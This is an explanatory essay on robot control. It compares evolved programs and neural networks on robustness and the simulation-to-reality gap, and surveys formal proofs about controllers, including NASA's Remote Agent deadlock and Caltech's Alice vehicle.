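Reynolds, who evolved the corridor followers, found that exact, repeatable tests produce brittle programs. For example, suppose a simulated vehicle always starts from the same spot and has perfect sensors, so the reading ahead is always 0.415 at the point where it must turn. A program can then succeed with the rule "turn if the reading is between 0.41 and 0.42", which works only at that point in that corridor.

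If the reading has random errors of up to 0.05 either way, it falls in that narrow band only one time in ten. A program that needs three such rules in a row then succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, and a program that responds to a wide range of readings does much better. Reynolds's noise weeded out brittle programs in this way. His fixed sensors made a good program easier to find, which is only indirect evidence of how robust the program is.

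Lee, who evolved programs for a small robot at Edinburgh, measured the effect of varied tests more directly. The programs had to avoid obstacles in simulation. Lee kept the language, population and number of generations the same and changed only the number of starting positions from which each program had to drive. These positions were drawn afresh for every generation from a set of 25. Lee did ten runs for each number of positions.

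Lee then put the final program from every run through 1,000 longer tests with new starting positions, random sensor and motor errors, and altered surroundings. A program passed if it avoided collisions in at least 99 per cent of these tests.

| Starting positions per generation | Programs that passed, out of 10 | Collision-free tests, worst program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0% |
| 5 | 6 | 45.5% |
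| 10 | 7 | 61.6% |
| 15 | 9 | 82.4% |
| 25 | 10 | 99.2% |

This is strong evidence for the second explanation, at least in simulation. All 50 programs had the same form and the same inputs, yet some never hit anything in more than 990 tests and one hit something in every test. Each search also considered the same number of programs, though judging each program took longer with more positions. Lee calculated that, if failed runs were repeated, using 15 positions instead of all 25 took about a third less computing for each good program.

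Lee defined robustness as success from new starting positions or among new objects, which other researchers would call generalization. He used "reliability" for coping with sensor and motor noise on a familiar task. The 1,000 tests mixed the two, so we can't tell from them which one benefited more.

### Evolved programs on physical robots

One way to avoid the reality gap is to evolve the programs on the robot itself. In *Real Time Control of a Khepera Robot using Genetic Programming*, Nordin and Banzhaf (1997) started from the idea that a computer language is a very general way to specify a robot's behaviour. Their robot, the Khepera, had two wheels and eight infrared sensors and was about 5.5 centimetres across. Their programs were sequences of machine instructions, such as adding two numbers or shifting the binary digits of one, which a small processor can run quickly.

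*An Online Method to Evolve Behavior and to Control a Miniature Robot* describes tests of this approach in two physical environments and on two tasks, avoiding obstacles and following objects. It reports fast learning and good generalization. The tests show that evolution can work with real sensor noise, but they didn't use a simulator, so they don't show whether programs transfer from simulation to reality better than networks do.

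A Khepera can bump into walls repeatedly without harm, but Ebner, in *Evolution of a control architecture for a mobile robot*, used a B21, a service robot heavy enough to do considerable damage. The motors cut out whenever the sonar detected anything within 40 centimetres of the robot's centre. The robot drove at 10 centimetres a second, and the program only decided whether to turn left, turn right or go straight. The program's score rewarded survival for up to five minutes and penalized turning more one way than the other.

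Testing 50 generations of 75 programs took 197 hours, spread over two months, so Ebner had time for only one run. The average survival time rose from 13 seconds in the first generation to 197 seconds in the fortieth. The best program had 457 points and survived 8 of 10 final tests. With so few tests, its true success rate could be from about 44 to 97 per cent.

In *Evolving a behavior-based control architecture*, Ebner and Zell began with Koza's primitives, which he had used with a population of 1,000, but got no results with a population of 75. To get results, they merged the robot's 24 sonar sensors into six groups of four and gave the program only the shortest distance in each group. They also replaced Koza's separate steps and turns with continuous driving.

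Merging the sensor readings shrank the search and also made the readings more reliable. If a wall returns no echo to one sensor, the merged value still registers it unless the other three sensors miss it too. If each sensor missed a wall one time in five, independently of the others, all four would miss it about once in 600 readings. In practice the benefit is smaller, because neighbouring sensors often face the same smooth wall and fail together. Any program that reads the merged values gets this protection, whatever its form.

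With these inputs, a very short program could do well. The best score in one set of 20 simulated runs went to this five-point rule:

```
(IFLTE FR FL TL TR)
```

FR and FL are the shortest distances at the front right and front left. The robot turns left if the right side is at least as close as the left, and otherwise turns right. This keeps it near the middle of a corridor. Only the much longer program ran on the physical robot, so we don't know whether the short one would have done better there.

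Another of Ebner and Zell's examples shows that a short program isn't necessarily robust. They hand-wrote a wall follower that used only two comparisons. It worked in a large simulated room but hit a door in a small one.

Ebner's simulations also agree with Lee's table. Of 20 runs at each setting, 2 succeeded with one test per program, 6 with two tests and 8 with three. A difference as large as the one between 2 and 8 would arise by chance about one time in 15, so this result would be weak evidence on its own.

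Lee, John Hallam and Henrik Lund tried to make the simulator more accurate. The Khepera recorded its sensor readings at many distances from an object, turning two degrees at a time and taking ten readings at each angle. The simulator looked up these measurements in a table instead of calculating the readings of an ideal sensor. A second table held the measured effect of every motor command.

Lee evolved three programs in this simulator, for avoiding obstacles, pushing a box and circling a box. Each passed all ten of its tests on the physical robot. These results contradict Brooks's prediction of near-certain failure, but they don't establish near-perfect reliability, because a program that fails a quarter of the time still has about a 6 per cent chance of passing ten tests in a row.

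A later program failed to transfer, and Lee traced the problem to the motor table. Lee had filled the table by starting the robot from rest, repeating one command 100 times, and averaging the movement. When a program switches rapidly between commands, the robot is still moving from the previous one, which the table did not capture. Brooks was right that the dynamics are hard to simulate, though many tasks don't require an exact simulation of them.

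### Jakobi's deliberately crude simulations

Nick Jakobi of the University of Sussex took the opposite approach to Lee's careful measurements. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, argued that a simulation can be crude and incomplete as long as controllers can't rely on the parts that are wrong. The method has three steps:

1. Choose the few facts about the robot and its surroundings that the task requires, such as how the sensors respond to a wall, and model them roughly.
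2. Vary everything else at random from one trial to the next, so that a controller that relies on it scores badly.
3. Vary the chosen facts slightly as well, so that a controller has to tolerate errors in the model.

Variation between trials matters because a controller can't count on noise that is strong in some trials and weak in others. In earlier experiments, Jakobi and colleagues had added more noise than the real robot had and kept it at the same level in every trial. Evolution then produced controllers that needed the noise, and they "failed miserably" on the robot. For example, a simulated robot that stops in front of a wall, unable to choose a side, may depend on random errors to nudge it away. A real robot with steadier sensors would stay stuck.

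Jakobi first tested the method on a Khepera robot in a T-shaped maze. As the robot drove up the stem, a lamp shone on it from the left or right, and at the junction it had to turn towards the side where the lamp had been. The controller therefore had to store which side the light came from.

The simulation represented a junction with two plain corridors. The robot drove along the first, then the simulation rotated it by 90 degrees and placed it in the middle of the second. This left a wall behind the robot where a real junction would have an opening, so the simulation randomly varied the wall's effect on the sensors between trials. It also varied the width of the corridors, from 13 to 23 centimetres, and a small bias in the speed of each wheel. The whole simulation took about 300 lines of code. Evolution covered the equivalent of 17 months of driving in about four hours.

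One of the resulting controllers succeeded in all 60 trials on the physical robot, including 20 in a corridor 11 centimetres wide, narrower than any in the simulation. A failure rate above 5 per cent is therefore unlikely.

The second test used a camera that hung from an overhead frame and moved like a wheeled robot. It had to approach a white triangle on a black wall and avoid a white square. Researchers at Sussex had earlier evolved controllers for this task directly on the machine, in about 36 hours. Those controllers were roughly 80 per cent reliable in suitable lighting, but failed if somebody opened the blinds. They failed completely when the group hung flashing lamps above the arena.

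Jakobi fixed very little about what the camera saw in his simulation. On a brightness scale from 0 to 15, points on the shapes always measured at least 14, and points on the surrounding wall at most 13. The floor and ceiling could have any brightness. Within these limits, brightness could flicker, change as the robot turned or stay constant, depending on the trial. Under the flashing lamps, the evolved controller steered the robot to the triangle in 98 of 100 trials with the triangle on the right and 97 of 100 with it on the left. One of the five failures happened while Jakobi was blocking the light as he polished the rails.

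All these controllers were neural networks, so a robot doesn't need a readable program to cross the reality gap. But the form of the network did matter. Jakobi began with the design from the earlier Sussex experiments, but repeated runs produced no controller that could cope with the varied simulation. Jakobi then switched to another kind of network, so the improvement over the earlier controllers can't all be due to the tests. Jakobi also accepted that controllers that use feedback tolerate inaccuracy far better than those that don't, which supports Nilsson.

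### Racing networks with a more cautious reward

The newer evidence for programs came partly from the simulated races in which programs finished unseen tracks and neural networks crashed. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs did better because they drove more slowly. They trained new networks with this reward at each moment:

β × V cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|d|

Here V is the car's speed, θ is its angle to the track, and d is its distance from the centre line. The first term rewards progress along the track. The others penalize moving sideways and driving away from the centre. The original experiments used β = 1, and Rajabpour and colleagues lowered it to 0.5.

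Suppose the car is at 10 degrees to the track and d is 0.3, on a scale where the edge of the track is 1. With β = 1, each extra unit of speed adds 0.98 − 0.17 − 0.30 = 0.51 to the reward. With β = 0.5, it adds 0.49 − 0.17 − 0.30 = 0.02, so the car gains almost nothing by going faster. If the car drifts a little further out, extra speed reduces the reward.

The next table compares the networks trained with this cautious reward with the original programs. The times are for one lap.

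| Track | Program | Cautious networks | Networks that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 (training) | 1:01 | 1:17 | 13 of 30 |
| CG Track 2 | 1:40 | 1:48 | 10 of those 13 |
| E-Road | 1:51 | 1:54 | 9 of those 13 |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 2:24 | 4 of 15 |
| Alpine 2 | 3:16 | 3:13 | 4 of those 4 |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | 2:46 | 4 of those 4 |

Between 69 and 100 per cent of the new networks that had learned their training track also finished the new tracks, where all three of the original networks had crashed. The new networks still received all 29 sensor readings. Changing the objective removed much of the gap without changing the form of the controller or its inputs.

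After training on Aalborg, the networks drove faster than the program on all three tracks, and were 33 seconds a lap faster on Ruudskogen.

These results still leave programs with some advantages. Most of the training runs with the cautious reward failed to learn even the training track. An engineer can discard those networks before using them, but this requires more training. A more serious problem is that three or four of the 13 networks that had learned CG-Speedway-1 crashed on each new track, and an engineer could not have predicted this from their success in training. All three runs of the program search produced programs that finished the new tracks. On Aalborg, the perfect record comes from only four networks, and a method that works half the time would succeed four times in a row one time in 16.

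The new races also included no sensor failures, so they don't show whether a cautious reward would narrow the programs' large lead when sensors fail.

Rajabpour and colleagues suspect that the programs, too, would crash on new tracks if a better search made them faster on the training tracks. They did not test this, but doing so would help separate the effect of the programs' form from the effect of their cautious driving.

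### Fewer inputs on larger grids

Another well-known comparison used Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. Its programs could check only its immediate surroundings, such as whether the square ahead was clear. In the original study, these programs often still worked when the grid grew from 8 or 12 squares a side to 100, but a network that received the whole grid as input failed on all five of the larger tasks.

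Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same local readings as the programs, plus the robot's last action. The last action can distinguish situations that produce identical local readings. For example, a robot halfway up a staircase senses the same squares whether it is climbing or descending, but its last action shows which way it was moving.

This network got perfect scores on four of the five tasks on the large grid: climbing stairs, escaping a maze, topping off markers and visiting four corners. The programs got perfect scores only on the stairs and the maze. On the fifth task, harvesting markers, the network scored 0.59 on the small grid and 0.04 on the large one, while the programs scored 0.45 and zero, respectively.

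The choice of inputs affects robustness. A robot that senses only the adjacent squares can learn to follow the right-hand wall, which works in a maze of any size. A network that receives the whole grid can instead learn patterns that hold only on small grids.

The inputs don't explain everything, because the form of a network can matter as much as the choice between a network and a program. The original study had also tried a network with local readings and a built-in memory. That network scored no more than 0.37 on any of the large grids and often failed to learn even the small ones. The simpler network had nearly the same inputs and did far better.

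It is also hard to say whether sparse inputs belong to the program or to its surroundings. The designers of the Karel language decided what its programs could sense, just as Koza had picked the primitives for his wall follower, and a network can benefit from the same decision. But in the racing task, the program search selected the two sensors that its accelerator program used. If a search for short programs reliably discards irrelevant sensors, that is an advantage of programs, even if a network does equally well once somebody has chosen its sensors.

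### Tasks that may still favour programs

A third comparison involved getting a car out of a parking space. The spaces were 12 to 13.5 units long in training and a tighter 11 to 12 in the test. Small state-machine programs succeeded from 26 per cent of starting positions in training and 16 per cent in the test. Networks fell much further, from 86 to 18 per cent, but still did slightly better on average in the test.

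The verdict is different if a controller must always work, because two of the 30 programs solved all 100 test cases and none of the 15 networks did. Rajabpour and colleagues conclude that programs generalized slightly better on this task but that neither kind was reliable.

Despite these results, they argue that the usual benchmarks undervalue programs, because simple networks can solve them too. Better benchmarks would require something that networks struggle to learn, such as keeping an ordered list of places still to visit.

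One proposed example is a maze with so few walls that following a wall does not lead to the exit. A language model, Qwen 2.5-Coder, wrote and revised programs for mazes 20 squares a side. After 21 rounds it produced breadth-first search, a standard method that explores all squares one step away, then all squares two steps away, and so on. The program solved every test maze, including those with 100 squares a side. Networks with memory solved about a tenth of the mazes of either size.

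This shows that a program can express a method that works on mazes of any size. It's weaker evidence about learning, because breadth-first search is in many textbooks and the language model had very probably seen it. The program search also ran only once. The method assumes that the robot can jump from one part of the maze to another, which a physical robot can't do.

### Separating the two explanations

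Most of these studies changed several things at once, or changed the tests for one kind of controller only. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to vary four things independently on the same task:

- **form:** a short program or a neural network
- **inputs:** a few chosen readings or every sensor
- **objective:** speed alone or speed with a penalty for risk
- **tests:** one exact starting position or conditions that change from trial to trial, as in Jakobi's method

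This gives 16 combinations. Eight training runs for each would produce 128 controllers, half of them programs and half networks. The same controllers would also divide 64 to 64 on each of the other three choices. That is enough to detect a difference between success rates of 70 and 90 per cent by the usual statistical standards. The analysis should include every run, even those that never learn the task, and all the controllers should get the same amount of computing.

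The researchers would then run each controller on a physical robot in new rooms, with some sensors failing. At ten trials of two minutes each, the tests would take about 43 hours, less than a quarter of the time Ebner's robot spent on one evolutionary run. They should record speed as well as collisions, because a controller that moves very slowly may only seem more robust.

If programs and networks performed about equally well under the same conditions, and varied tests and a cautious objective helped both, the controller's form would explain little of its robustness. If programs kept a clear lead in every combination of conditions, Nilsson and today's advocates would be right to credit the form. If programs led only when the controllers received input from every sensor or trained on a single exact test, the restricted language would be compensating for the designers' poor choices, and an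 engineer could get the same benefit by choosing better inputs and tests.

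## What could be proved about these controllers?

Even varied tests cover only a sample of the situations a robot may meet, while a proof can cover all of them if its assumptions are true of the robot and its surroundings. Researchers proved several kinds of statements about early controllers, and the assumptions they needed varied considerably.

### Why a universal program reaches its goal

Nilsson wrote that it is "easy to see" that a universal T-R program always reaches its goal if there are no sensing or execution errors. He left out the proof, but it is short. In a universal program, some rule always applies, and each rule's action leads to a condition higher in the list. The first true condition therefore keeps moving up the list until it is the top one, which is the goal.

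1. Some rule always applies, so there is always such an n.
2. If n is 1, the robot has reached its goal.
3. Otherwise, the robot carries out rule n's action, which will eventually make a higher condition true.
4. Rule n's condition stays true until then, because it is the weakest condition under which the action works. If carrying on will succeed in ten seconds, then a second from now carrying on will succeed in nine.
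5. So n never rises, and it keeps falling until it reaches 1. In a list of m rules, it can fall at most m − 1 times.

For the dock robot, n is 3 while the robot turns, 2 while it drives and 1 when it arrives.

The proof needs five assumptions:

- The conditions that the computer evaluates match the world.
- Every action has its normal effect.
- Nothing else undoes the robot's progress, for example by moving the dock.
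- The computer evaluates the list so quickly that the world hardly changes in the meantime.
- The list really has the regression property for this robot in this room.

Nilsson's sentence mentions only the first two assumptions. He discussed outside events in the next paragraph and timing later in the article. The proof relies most on the last assumption, because the definition of the regression property already contains most of the conclusion. Someone still has to show that each action has the effect it should. The proof also sets no time limit, so a robot satisfies it however long it takes to reach its dock.

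### When steps fail

Nilsson expected a universal program to succeed even if actions sometimes failed, as long as they didn't fail "too often". He said a probabilistic analysis was possible but did not give one.

Here is a simple version. Suppose the robot must complete five steps in a row, each attempt succeeds with probability p, and any failure sends the robot back to the start. Let E(k) be the average number of attempts it needs to complete k steps in a row. To complete k steps, it must first complete k − 1 and then make one more attempt, which succeeds only a fraction p of the time. So:

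E(k) = (E(k − 1) + 1) / p, with E(0) = 0

If p is 0.5, the first five values of E(k) are 2, 6, 14, 30 and 62. The next table compares this with a milder case, in which a robot that fails a step stays where it is and tries again.

| Success rate per step | Attempts if failure means starting again | Attempts if the robot repeats the step |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| 90% | 6.9 | 5.6 |
| 50% | 62 | 10 |
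| 20% | 3,905 | 25 |

The robot is certain to reach its goal eventually in every row. But at ten seconds an attempt, 62 attempts take about ten minutes and 3,905 take almost 11 hours. Whether failures happen "too often" therefore depends on how much progress each one undoes as well as on how common they are.

The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, so it doesn't apply to a robot chasing a bottle that somebody keeps moving away.

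### What a machine can "know"

Rosenschein and Kaelbling wanted to prove that a controller's internal signals were true. In *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties* (1986), they defined knowledge as a correlation between the state of a machine and the state of its surroundings, whereas many AI researchers held that a machine knows a fact if it has stored a sentence stating it or can deduce one. Kaelbling and Rosenschein's *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents* (1990) gave an exact definition: a variable x carries the information that p if p is true in every possible state of the world in which x has its present value.

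By this definition, a signal meant to show that the way ahead is clear may carry less information than its designer intended. If the signal can also be on when the sonar misses a smooth wall, it carries only the information that no echo came back.

Rosenschein showed in 1989 how to compile a machine whose signals are true by design. The paper is an appendix to the final report on the project, Rosenschein and Kaelbling's *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems* (1990). The designer specifies what the inputs mean, what the stored values should mean, what is true at the start, and how the world can change in one tick of the machine's clock. At each tick, the machine computes:

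new value = R(S(M(input) and M(old value)))

M maps a value to the statement it stands for. S derives what must be true one tick later, and R maps the result to a value that represents it. The compiler carries out these derivations in advance, so every update takes the same amount of time.

The proof is by induction. The stored value is true at the start because the designer's description of the start is true. If the input and the stored value are true at one tick, then S gives a statement that is true at the next tick. R only returns a value whose meaning follows from this statement, so the new value is also true.

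Rosenschein's own example was a value giving a lower limit on somebody's age. For the dock robot, the value could be a lower limit on the free distance ahead. Suppose the stored limit is 1 metre, the robot drives straight at 0.2 metres a second, and the clock ticks ten times a second. If the range finder returns nothing for five ticks, the robot subtracts 2 centimetres at each tick and still "knows" that the next 90 centimetres are clear.

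Suppose a person is walking towards the robot at 1 metre a second. The gap shrinks by 12 centimetres a tick, so after five ticks it may be only 40 centimetres. The induction is still valid, but the designer's description of how the world changes is wrong. If the designer allows for people walking, the machine subtracts 12 centimetres a tick and its limit is correct again, but the robot becomes more cautious in an empty room.

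Kaelbling and Rosenschein could prove less about the robot's actions. Their Gapps compiler turned goals into programs in which every action "leads to" the goal. When the goal is to bring something about, this means only that the action doesn't rule out success later. A robot that spins forever meets this requirement, because at any moment it could still stop and drive to the dock. They acknowledged that the definition might seem too weak, but explained that progress is hard to define without referring to a particular task. Nilsson's regression property does require progress, so the programmer has more to establish.

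### A can-clearing robot with a time limit

*Reasoning about Goal-Directed Real-Time Teleo-Reactive Programs* (Dongol, Hayes and Robinson, 2014) gives T-R programs an exact meaning in terms of time. Its logic describes intervals instead of single moments, which suits actions that last. Each proof pairs a "rely" condition, about what the surroundings will do, with a "guarantee" about what the robot will do in return.

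Dongol and colleagues' example robot moves cans from a table to a depot. It turns until it sees a can, opens its grippers, drives to the can and grips it. Then it turns until it sees the depot, drives there and lets go. They proved that if there is a can on the table at the start, the robot will have delivered one and opened its grippers within a time L.

They split the proof with a theorem that a short computer program can apply automatically. For this robot, the program produced seven statements about progress, one for each use of an action, and six about not losing the progress already made. L is the sum of the seven actions' time limits. If the robot turns at 90 degrees a second, drives at 0.2 metres a second over at most 3 metres, and takes 2 seconds to open or close its grippers, then:

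L = 4 + 2 + 15 + 2 + 4 + 15 + 2 = 44 seconds

The surroundings have to meet these conditions:

- The sensors are accurate and respond without delay.
- While the robot sees no can, at least one can on the table stays still.
- A can that the robot sees but isn't holding stays still.
- The depot never moves.
- Nobody takes a can out of the grippers, or out of the depot while the robot is letting go.

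Dongol and colleagues found some of these conditions by attempting the proof. They first required that some can on the table always stay still, then realized that this would rule out picking up the last one. Their idealized robot changes speed instantly, and its "forward" action always moves it forward, so a single obstacle on the table would invalidate the 44-second figure.

Clark, Dongol and Robinson (2019), in *Temporal Logic Semantics for Teleo-Reactive Robotic Agent Programs*, used a logic with operators such as "always" and "eventually", and sorted the assumptions by type. They proved that if a robot sees no bottle and turns on the spot, it will eventually see one:

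- Action: the command to turn makes the robot rotate at 90 degrees a second, and the robot stays in place unless it receives a command to move.
- Physics: if the robot keeps rotating in this way, a bottle will eventually be in front of it.
- Sensor: whenever a bottle is in front of the robot, the program records that the robot sees one.

The proof also assumes that nothing interferes with the rotation. If the robot never saw a bottle, the program would keep it turning, so a bottle would eventually be in front of it and the program would record one. This is a contradiction, so the robot must see a bottle.

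If an engineer discovers that the wheels slip by up to 10 per cent, sorting the assumptions makes it clear that the action assumption has to change. The physics assumption would have to change too, because it covers only a rotation of exactly 90 degrees a second. The physics assumption also contains most of the conclusion. Clark and colleagues point out that it even covers an empty table, by requiring that somebody eventually puts a bottle there.

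### The Remote Agent's deadlock

NASA's Remote Agent, a much larger program, controlled the Deep Space 1 probe during an experiment in May 1999. It had a planner, a part that diagnosed faults, and an Executive that carried out the plan by running many tasks at once. Gat had developed the language used to write the Executive.

*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how NASA researchers used SPIN, a model checker, to check part of the Executive in April and May 1997. A model checker explores every state that a simplified, finite version of a program can reach, under every order in which its tasks might take turns. If a state breaks a requirement, the checker lists the steps that lead to it.

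The researchers turned about 3,000 lines of code into a 500-line model, then checked two requirements. Before ending, a task had to release everything it had reserved. Tasks also had to stop if the spacecraft lost a condition they depended on, such as a camera being on. SPIN found five errors, four of them caused by tasks interrupting each other at bad moments. The Executive's programmers said that testing would probably have missed them.

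One error was in a task that watched for changes on the spacecraft. The task checked whether anything new had happened and, if not, slept until the next signal. If a signal arrived after the check but before the task went to sleep, the task missed it.

The Remote Agent took control of the probe on 17 May 1999. By the next morning it had met 70 per cent of its objectives, but then the Executive froze. Another part of its code contained the same mistake, which left two tasks each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. Engineers found the cause that day, and the Remote Agent met its remaining objectives that Friday. The deadlock had never occurred in more than 300 hours of whole-system testing on the ground.

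The researchers could not have found this error in 1997, because programmers wrote that part of the code after the check had ended. After the failure, the researchers spent a weekend looking for the error without being told where it was. One group picked out about 700 lines of suspicious code. Another built a model of that code, and a checker found the deadlock in the model. Members of both groups recognized the pattern from 1997, which made the search easier.

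The Remote Agent is strong evidence that model checking can find dangerous errors that testing misses, but weaker evidence that it can show a program to be free of errors. The researchers modelled only part of the code, and they simplified that part by hand without proving that the model kept all the code's errors.

### Alice at the intersection

The Remote Agent's tasks blocked each other without any help from the spacecraft. Alice, Caltech's van in the 2007 DARPA contest, failed because its software and its steering interacted badly. Wongpiromsarn, Mitra and colleagues, in *Verification of Periodically Controlled Hybrid Systems* (2009), report that Alice completed two of its three qualifying tasks. In the third, it had to turn left into traffic, but it got stuck in the intersection, repeatedly starting and stopping, and almost caused a collision. Mitra, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2013),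 in *Safety-Critical Systems*, explain the cycle:

1. The path planner chose a sharp left turn while Alice was moving slowly.
2. To protect the steering gear, the software limited how quickly the wheels could turn at low speed. Alice could not follow the path and drifted off it.
3. The obstacle-avoidance software braked because Alice was too far from its path.
4. The planner chose a new path with an even sharper turn.

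Each component did what its designers intended. The team had tested each one separately, using informal assumptions about the others, and more than 480 kilometres of test driving had not revealed the problem.

The researchers later proved that a corrected model of Alice always stays within a fixed distance of its path. They used an invariant, a set of states that the vehicle cannot leave once inside. In this set, Alice is close to its path, points roughly along it, and travels below a maximum speed. They avoided solving the equations of motion by showing that whenever Alice reaches the edge of the set, its motion takes it back inside. The proof requires that the brakes don't come on too often, that turns aren't too sharp for the length of the path, and that the controller updates its commands often enough for the vehicle's speed.

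A simplified example shows why the length of the path's straight stretches matters. Suppose each turn adds up to 0.4 metres to Alice's distance from its path, and each straight stretch halves that distance. If Alice starts a stretch at most 0.8 metres off, it is at most 0.4 metres off at the end and at most 0.8 after the next turn, so it always stays within 0.8 metres. If the stretches are shorter and remove only a quarter of the distance, the limit doubles to 1.6 metres.

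In the intersection, Alice braked repeatedly while trying to make turns that were too sharp. A proof before the contest would have given the planner's designers limits on braking and on the sharpness of turns, but they would still have had to make the planner respect those limits.

Alice as a whole had too many combined states for a model checker to handle. *Formal Verification of an Autonomous Vehicle System* therefore splits the requirements for the whole system into requirements for each component, then checks the components separately. This method verified that different modules of Alice's software kept their states consistent. Mitra and colleagues warn that checking components is not enough by itself. They recommend that designers write down everything the rest of the system might do to a component, even if it seems unlikely, and check the component against all of it.

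### What "verifiable" means today

Hu, Zhang and Baier's 2026 pole-balancing program shows what today's advocates of programs can verify. If the cart is still and centred and the pole isn't swinging, the program's test reduces to −0.16 − 6.6a > 0, where a is the pole's angle in radians. The program then pushes left exactly when a is below −0.024, or when the pole leans more than 1.4 degrees to the left.

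One line of algebra proves this for every possible angle, which no number of tests could do. A large network can't be checked so simply. But the proof covers only a single decision, as does the limit that Verma and colleagues proved for their racing car's accelerator.

Proving that the pole never falls requires equations for the cart and the pole, including their masses, the pole's length, the strength of each push and the time between decisions. The program contains none of these. Its perfect score comes from test runs, and it might drop a longer pole. Today's claim that programs are verifiable means that they are in a form that people and proof tools can handle, which is a more modest claim than Nilsson's that a universal program reaches its goal.

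### The program's form or a model of its surroundings

Dongol and colleagues argue that the form of a T-R program makes proofs easier. The order of the rules indicates what each action is supposed to achieve, so a computer could split up their proof. When they rewrote the can robot's program as eight separate rules with every condition spelled out, the purpose of each rule became hard to see, and they could no longer prove things about parts of the program and combine the results.

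Building a model of the Remote Agent to check in SPIN took about 12 person-weeks, largely because the Remote Agent's language was much richer than SPIN's. Checking the model took about one week. A smaller language would have saved much of the modelling work. A teleo-reactive program would also have avoided the Remote Agent's mistake, because it keeps testing whether a condition is true instead of waiting for a signal that it has changed.

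The opposing view, which Brooks expressed about Flakey, is that a proof is only as reliable as its model of the robot and its surroundings. For example, Alice's software might have worked on a van that could turn its wheels faster. Some methods of proof hardly depend on the controller's form. Mitra and colleagues describe one that starts from ordinary simulations. Suppose someone has shown that any two runs starting within 1 centimetre of each other stay within 5 centimetres for ten seconds. If a simulated robot stays more than 5 centimetres from every obstacle during that time, no run that starts within 1 centimetre of its starting point can hit anything in those ten seconds. Fifty such simulations would cover every starting point on a line a metre long.

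In principle this works for a neural network as well as a program, but somebody has to establish how far apart the runs can drift. That may be difficult if the robot can pass a chair on either side, because two runs that start a millimetre apart may pass it on opposite sides.

The program's form matters a great deal when proving that software is free of internal errors, such as the Remote Agent's deadlock, and the proof may need no physics. The model of the robot and its surroundings matters more when proving that a robot will reach its dock or stay on its path. A simple program makes that proof easier, but if the model is wrong, the proof doesn't apply to the real robot. An engineer with a month to verify the dock robot would probably learn more by measuring how its wheels slip and when its sonar fails than by rewriting its controller in a smaller language.
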